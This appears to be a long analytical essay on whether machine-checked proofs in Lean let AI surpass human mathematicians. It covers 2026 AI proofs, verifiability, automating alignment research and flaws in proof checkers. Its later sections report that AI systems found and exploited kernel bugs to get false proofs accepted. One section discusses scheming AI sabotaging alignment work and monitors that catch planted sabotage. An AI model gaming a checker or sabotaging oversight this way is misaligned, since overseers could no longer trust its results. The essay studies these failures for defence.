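5. Many other tasks have rewards that depend as little on human judgement, such as tests for programs and measurements for materials. (This premise extends the lesson to other fields.)
6. Training can therefore pass human ability in those tasks too. (General conclusion.)

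Premise 1 explains why a checker is worth having, and premise 2 follows from the definition of soundness. Premise 3 is the uncertain one within mathematics, since a system may stop improving even when its reward has no ceiling. AlphaProof kept improving with more computing, but HyperTree Proof Search almost stopped finding new proofs on its competition-style problems. Both systems also worked on problems that people had already solved, so their results cannot show whether progress continues past the human level.

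Four results from 2026 come closer to testing step 4. They show what AI systems can achieve when a kernel checks the finished proof, but not whether kernel rewards in training gave the systems that ability.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 Claude wrote one in Lean, following a simplified version of his argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, supplied occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", according to Anthropic. Claude's early attempts failed because its agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University, DAPLab, built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab,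 2026). Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, and the agents used this map to choose what to prove next.

Besides its superhuman speed, the formalisation shows what a sound checker does for long projects. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be

0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in seven trillion. Because the kernel checks every theorem, an agent can use another agent's work without rereading it, and errors of logic do not build up. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon".

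### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that breaks down in this way. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that gets thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

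On 1 September, OpenAI's staff set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several easier ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, in total. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

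People chose the problem and directed the computing, while the agents worked out the proof. Mathematicians had also pioneered the approach. Scientific American reports that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. By 15 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had applied that pair's method to the version without viscosity, using Anthropic's models. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of that work, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication.

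AI produced the proof at superhuman speed, and it solved a problem that people had not solved. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important AI proof to date "by a significant margin", provided it held up. According to Understanding AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

### Yang–Mills

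Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem about it has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound without simplifying approximations, and the second is to show that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part.

The model built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If Witten is right, the model mainly did work that too few people had been available to do.

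The result is nonetheless superhuman in two senses, because people had not solved the problem and could not easily check the solution. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it. They confirmed that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not released when Mint reported on it.

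Witten guesses that the second part is "pretty far off", because nobody has laid the groundwork for it as Balaban did for the first. An early AI proof of the second part would therefore be much better evidence than a proof of the first that these systems can work without human groundwork.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part is ½. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed but raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Few people expected much more so soon. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI, and expert forecasters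 gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov counted how many times over a function vanishes at a point. Calculus can detect this, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to it. Alpöge's new ideas for a simplified case led him and Claude to try a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which supplies part of what is missing. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such surprises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which he warned that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

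This is the strongest of the four results on difficulty, since specialists had tried for 167 years, and nobody could check the original proof unaided. It is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because a person worked with the AI. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". People may also have been closer to a proof than its reception suggests. When Alpöge made his announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written a draft of more than 900 pages, though it still had substantial gaps.

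The proof's standing has since improved. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the 76,000-line version passed all six kernels he ran on 26 November. The 265-page draft of his own readable account, dated 22 November, still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December some winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had begun to understand the argument.

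In all four cases, people had supplied a proof, a programme or a line of attack before the AI system finished the work. The results are therefore better evidence that AI can outdo people at carrying out an approach than at devising one. They also come from general-purpose language models, which are first trained on human writing. Silver wants a purer test, and his company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor, and its announcement describes an ambition more than a result.

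### Yudkowsky's reading of the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, took the Riemann proof as a sign that dangerous general capability may be close. The newsletter thezvi reproduces his post in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. His first reason is that, over three decades, people had named this problem as the one whose solution should cause alarm. Because the problem was chosen in advance, sceptics have a much weaker case for saying, as they could of earlier results, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

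His second reason is that the methods should carry over to anything that "you can definitely test", which includes "make AI better at making AI". He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stock is not immediately deadly, but the process that made it may lead to something deadly. He also thinks there may be little warning, since only a week earlier forecasters had expected the hypothesis to be proved in 2035.

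Yudkowsky's second reason applies premise 5 to AI research and does not require AI to become good at things nobody can test. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. On Yudkowsky's view, such a system could be dangerous if it was also good at improving AI. His argument therefore depends largely on how testable AI research is. A program that makes training faster is easy to test by timing it. A new way of training a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing to evaluate, far longer than the few seconds in Wei's conditions.

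The first reason rules out one kind of coincidence, but a warning sign is reliable only if the assumption behind it is true. Understanding AI recounts that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof came instead from one mathematician and a language model, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the main steps covers only October and November. If a good approach and a checker were enough, a proof of the hypothesis is weaker evidence of general capability than the people who chose it as a warning sign supposed.

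Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, draws much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky from the problem's difficulty. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he argues that AI research is intellectually easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI models can already automate it, and that in other fields AI now lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This assumes that proofs and laboratory problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. The experimentation that remains is also a large task. Silver and Sutton themselves expect the time needed for real-world trials, such as those for a new drug, to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

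## The case that formal mathematics is an exception

Formal mathematics needs no real-world trials, and this is one of several advantages that other fields may lack. On the view that its lesson does not extend far, a training loop such as AlphaProof's works because the task has five properties that rarely occur together:

1. The goal is exact. The formal statement fixes what counts as success before anyone starts.
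2. The verdict is cheap and almost instant, so a system can learn from millions of attempts.
3. The verdict has no noise. The kernel gives the same proof the same answer every time, so a single success is reliable enough to learn from.
4. Failure costs only computing time. Provers fail at most of what they try, and a rejected proof harms nobody.
5. Problems never run out. Programs can translate them from ordinary text or generate variants, and the same kernel checks them all.

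Chess and Go have all five as well, so AlphaZero's success there says little about fields that lack them.

Some of these properties can make up for the lack of others. A noisy verdict does little harm if a system can repeat an attempt many times and average the results, but slow or dangerous attempts rule this out. A field that lacks several properties may therefore be much harder to train in than a field that lacks only one.

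### Three tasks outside mathematics

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two antibiotics for a patient. If the patient recovers, the doctor cannot tell whether the other drug would have worked too, or whether the patient needed a drug at all, so one outcome is weak evidence. If one drug cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas a kernel needs only one check to verify a proof. An AI system also cannot try treatments at random on patients, as a prover tries tactics, and new cases arrive only when people fall ill. The goal of treatment is fairly exact for an infection but less so for a cancer patient, who may prefer comfort to a few more months of life. Hindustan Times makes the related point that in medicine and materials science, no software can certify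 an answer that nobody can explain.

A company's strategy lacks all five properties. When a supermarket chain considers expanding abroad, its directors may disagree about whether to aim for profit in two years or market share in ten. The result takes years to arrive, and exchange rates and competitors also affect it. A company that makes one such decision a year has ten results after a decade, and a bad decision can bankrupt it. A simulated market would offer unlimited practice at no risk, but the reward would measure success in the simulation.

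Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is a mixed case. Suppose a team builds a monitor, a program that watches an AI system for signs of sabotage. The team can plant sabotage in some code and count how often the monitor catches it. This test is exact, quick and harmless. But the most important question is whether the monitor would work on a future system more capable than its designers. The team can't test that until such a system exists, and by then a failure could be a disaster.

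### Verifiability and uneven ability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a general argument of this kind in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He argues that the best predictor of what AI can learn is whether people can verify the result, because this determines how far a system can "practice" the task. Practice requires that the system can restart the task and attempt it many times, and that each attempt can be rewarded automatically. Karpathy contrasts this with ordinary software, which automates what a programmer can specify.

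If a task does not allow practice, a system has to imitate people, or its developers have to hope that skill from other tasks carries over. Karpathy uses this to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven, or "jagged". According to the longer extract on MarketNews, he expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, possibly beyond the level of top experts. He expects creative and strategic tasks to lag, along with those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, describes a later example, in which models that excel at code and mathematics give poor advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. (Anyone who walks leaves the car behind.)

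Dubach adds that developers build more practice environments for verifiable fields. If so, part of the unevenness reflects where developers have put their effort, and it could shrink if they found good ways to score other tasks.

Timothy Lee draws on a similar idea in Understanding AI. He suggests that AI could master the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the intelligence behind the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Planning a wedding is hard to practise, since the couple and their families may want different things and the planner gets one attempt. Lee also considers the opposite possibility, that proving the Riemann Hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models better, in which case the proof could foreshadow faster progress.

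Some optimists share part of this doubt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was almost certain about programming. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes a passage in which his remaining uncertainty is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

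The exception may also be wider than formal mathematics. Defector reports a series of major AI results in theoretical computer science, which is as deductive as mathematics, but mixed results in physics, where researchers need experiments to choose between theories. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, though a single failure is weak evidence, especially on a problem that physicists have not solved either. If the pattern holds, the exception depends on whether researchers in a field can settle questions by reasoning alone or need empirical evidence.

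### Would automation speed up capability before safety?

If AI advances fastest where results are easy to check, it may automate the research that makes AI more capable before the research that makes it safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this danger in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, which includes much research on AI capability, people check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and thinking about the distant future, can't rely on experiments or formal checks. People have to evaluate it by thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers their record of reaching agreement this way much weaker.

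Counting how often a monitor catches planted sabotage is normal science, while deciding whether the result would hold for a far more capable system depends partly on conceptual arguments. Other AI systems could help people evaluate these arguments, but Carlsmith doubts that this help would be enough in every case. For instance, he thinks it would be hard to help average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

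Evaluation becomes harder still if the AI system doing the research is scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Such a system could sabotage its work or withhold its best ideas, so evaluators would have to catch deliberate faults as well as honest mistakes. Sabotage is much less of a problem in formal mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A scheming system could still refuse to look for a proof.

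Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly hopeful. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual alignment research. He points out that evaluation problems also slow down capability research and other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he concedes that the solutions might come too late, after AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Unlike those who see mathematics as an exception, Carlsmith groups it with physics and biology because people have strong methods for evaluating all three, and he treats conceptual research as the unusual case.

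A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that people can ultimately measure capability by objective quantities, such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, but have only fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. Developers can also recover from a failure in capability research and try again, but may not be able to after a serious alignment failure. The commenter concludes that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and that no amount of work on automating alignment research could remove that risk. Lermen (2026), in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, also argues that automated AI research could lead to an unrecoverable alignment failure, partly because oversight breaks down at scale and capabilities amplify themselves.

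Revenue is a poor reward compared with a proof checker's verdict, since it arrives slowly and depends on prices and competitors. But the pessimistic argument requires only a difference in feedback, and capability research also has quicker measures, such as test scores and training speed. The point about recovery is harder to answer, because Carlsmith's plan relies on experiments with systems that people can still correct, and the lessons would have to hold for systems that they may not be able to correct.

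### What the kernel does not score in mathematics

Even in mathematics, the kernel checks only part of what people want from a proof. For most of the subject's history, someone had to follow a proof's reasoning to check it, so checking a proof usually showed mathematicians why the theorem was true. The Riemann proof convinced them without showing them why. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct, but he also told the New York Times, as quoted by Hindustan Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere.

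Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad was connected to the rival effort through Alessandro Masullo, whose doctoral thesis he had supervised, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal also thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account before announcing the result, as The Algorithmic Bridge reports.

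Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agreed that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", but he defended Alpöge. He used the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. According to Hindustan Times, Calegari argued that Alpöge had found the right book and had never presented himself as its author in the usual sense. Conrad's objection assumes that anyone who publishes a proof should be able to explain it, whereas Calegari regards the proof as something for mathematicians to start working on.

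A training loop that uses only the kernel's verdict gives an illuminating proof and an opaque one the same reward. Alpöge wrote that his code "is full of garbage". But many mathematicians value illumination most, and no program can compute it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* cites a 1994 essay in which William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued that the measure of success is whether mathematicians' work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics.

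Calegari wants mathematicians to rely more on such judgements. In a guest post on Tao's blog, summarised in News.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he proposes that they assess every paper as if AI had helped to write it. Authors would have to explain why a result is interesting, and journals would give more weight to ideas and exposition. Only people can make these judgements at present, so they would have the same limits as human ratings in any other field.

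### Explanation after the proof

The usual reply is that explanation can follow once people know a theorem is true, as it has before. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. However, that proof may have been unusually easy to condense. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it used many things people "had toyed with" but never put together.

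Explanations of the full Riemann proof also began to appear within days. Rubinstein set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000, so if another argument shows that it is smaller, no such number exists.

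On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note written with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its argument. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if the resulting average stays below a certain bound, the Riemann Hypothesis is true, because even one zero off the critical line would make the average exceed that bound. She relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, showing that the average does stay below the bound, so her note does not explain why the bound holds.

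The kernel helps with this work because, as *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) points out, people can rewrite a proof and have Lean confirm that it still holds. A program can also reward shorter rewrites, but a shorter proof is not always clearer. Sernau and his colleagues released two versions of the Riemann proof, and the one they wrote for readability has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. The kernel can't check accounts in ordinary language. Root.cz mentions two such accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, prepared with substantial help from AI systems, that no independent reader had fully reviewed.

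It is still uncertain whether the proof will supply the new ideas that Maynard hoped for. The New Indian Express quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the achievement to strip-mining. But on 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the new Lean code compiles and assumes exactly three outside results as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

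## Whether the checker can be fooled or given the wrong statement

An axiom that misstates a published theorem can ruin a proof without causing any error in Lean. More generally, verification can fail in four places:

- The kernel can have a bug that makes it accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms.
- The software around the kernel, such as the compiler, can give a wrong answer even though the kernel works correctly.
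- The formal statement can differ from the theorem people have in mind, whether in its definitions, its hypotheses or the axioms behind it.
- The formal proof can differ from the written proof that accompanies it, so that the written one remains unverified.

Programmers can repair the kernel and the surrounding software, then recheck old proofs. But a person has to read a formal statement to judge whether it is faithful, or read two arguments to judge whether they are the same, because both judgments depend on what people meant.

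### A theorem with an impossible hypothesis

Suppose the intended theorem is that if two positive real numbers a and b add up to 1, then 4ab is at most 1. The translator writes ℕ, for the natural numbers, instead of ℝ:

```
example (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (h : a + b = 1) : 4 * a * b ≤ 1 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

Two positive whole numbers add up to at least 2, so no a and b satisfy the hypotheses. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finds that contradiction. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because a theorem about all such a and b is true when there are none. The same two tactics would prove that 4ab = 1,000, and the list of axioms would show nothing unusual.

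One test for contradictory hypotheses is to look for values that satisfy them all. In the intended theorem, a = b = ½ works. In research mathematics, finding an example can be a hard problem. The bad hypothesis may also be far from the theorem, since a Lean file can declare its assumptions once, near the top. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) warns that inconsistent variables placed before a theorem can make a worthless proof look believable.

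### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey had written independently in Rust, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the file exploited two unrelated faults, one in each kernel.

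Lean's fault involved inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because the tree type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its constructors never used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A meaningless expression there was enough to prove `False`, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

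Lean's front end normally catches such an expression before the kernel receives it. The exploit used metaprogramming to bypass the front end, since metaprogramming lets code in a Lean file send definitions directly to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura considers this misguided. An attacker could also write compiled Lean files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

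Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a type name in terms that extract a field from a structure, and the proof used such a term. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's current version had a fix, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

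On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of his report. The bug was serious because the exploit also worked against Comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the release notes. Comparator compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checks the proof in isolation. According to Lean's *Comparator*, running nanoda as well was optional. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect Comparator.

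A second kernel gives only limited protection. If two kernels each accepted one bad proof in a million at random, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. This calculation does not apply if an AI system searches for a proof that exploits a fault in each. Kernels can also share faults. The kernel lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's own kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the design.

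De Moura expected more such cases, saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel. The first postmortem lists six corrections, and nanoda had caught all of these mistakes. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, on a hunt for soundness bugs in the kernel. By October, he was describing AI agents as very effective at finding the kernel's vulnerabilities. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had such bugs too, including the long-established Isabelle.

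### What the verified kernels prove

Lean's developers responded with two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron, and formal proofs about how they behave. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of that set. It interprets `False` as the empty set, so a collection with a model cannot contain a proof of `False`. The same result could not be proved for a kernel with the Collatz bug, because that kernel accepted a proof of `False`.

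The guarantee depends on the consistency of the set theory behind the model, which the proof assumes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. People also have to read the consistency theorem to confirm that it says what its authors intend.

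The proof covers only con-leche's algorithm, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program behave differently. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, reduces this risk. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. The same mistake is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is much more trustworthy. De Moura still calls con-leche "not bulletproof". Lean can now run con-leche and con-ron alongside nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, including a version of the last that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

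### Faults outside the kernel

Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault that the security company Trail of Bits found while reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The fault was in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. The tactic `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the answer. Ilunga used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it was not, then used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

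`native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled code is correct, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing axioms showed this axiom beside the three standard ones, so anyone who ran it could see that the proof also depended on the compiler. Readers who looked only for error messages would have missed it. The company Harmonic used `native_decide` in its proofs for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

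Sometimes a fault involves both the kernel and the surrounding software. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented another false proof of Fermat's theorem. The proof used code that bypasses Lean's type checks to create a "natural number" with the value −4,294,967,296. Lean then accepted that this number was neither greater than a certain large number nor less than or equal to it. The proof passed SafeVerify, a tool similar to Comparator.

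### Statements that are hard to read

Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass, so mistakes that make a statement false tend to show up when provers fail. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove, such as the impossible hypothesis above, is more dangerous because provers succeed and the mistake can go unnoticed.

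A Lean expert would notice the error in two lines of code, but many statements depend on far more. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, uses over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The crucial definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author, Buzzard, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups' definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning does not rule out definitions that are too broad, because they make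 the theorem easier to prove.

A Lean theorem may also faithfully state a result other than the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Of the roughly 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

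### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

A Lean proof can compile and prove the right theorem even when the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but they wrote a false proof of this that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the false proof into Lean code that compiles, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

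Lean code can differ from the written proof whenever an AI system revises the code until the kernel accepts it, since the kernel does not compare the two. Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about an operator N, which differentiates a function F in a fixed direction. To bound the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code uses m + 5.

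The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up the waves that make up F. For a wave of frequency k, taking m derivatives contributes a factor of up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can contribute another |k|. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F supplies a factor of |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The terms in the paper's sum therefore shrink like

|k|ᵐ × |k| × |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = |k|⁻³,

while those in the Lean proof shrink like |k|⁻⁴. Both sums are finite, but the Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative.

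The other difference is in an estimate involving pressure, part of a proof that two solutions must coincide. Let B measure the size of the difference between the solutions in a region of radius about R, and let A measure the size of that difference's gradient. Up to constant factors, the two bounds are:

- Paper: [(B + 1)·√B] / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)
- Lean: (√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)

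The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A. The two proofs use different methods, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof establishes the theorem without verifying the paper's argument, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This would explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that the written proof still needs a referee. The mismatch does not affect anyone who relies only on the final theorem, but borrowing the lemma means relying on an estimate that these checks did not verify.

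De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that community members ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The article also mentions a dispute over whether the result answers the original Navier–Stokes question, which these checkers can't settle.

### Limits of automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can guarantee faithful translation in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the least natural number for which the equation x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. It sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives r the value 1, and Lean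 accepts the statement even though the textbook never properly defined r.

A faithful translator would have to notice that n does not exist. This is easy here, but with nine or more unknowns such equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The equation therefore has no solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can always tell whether this is the case. Even a device that solved the halting problem (deciding whether a given program halts on a given input) would not be enough, because there are infinitely many inputs. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists", Bastounis and colleagues obtain problems at every higher level of this kind of difficulty.

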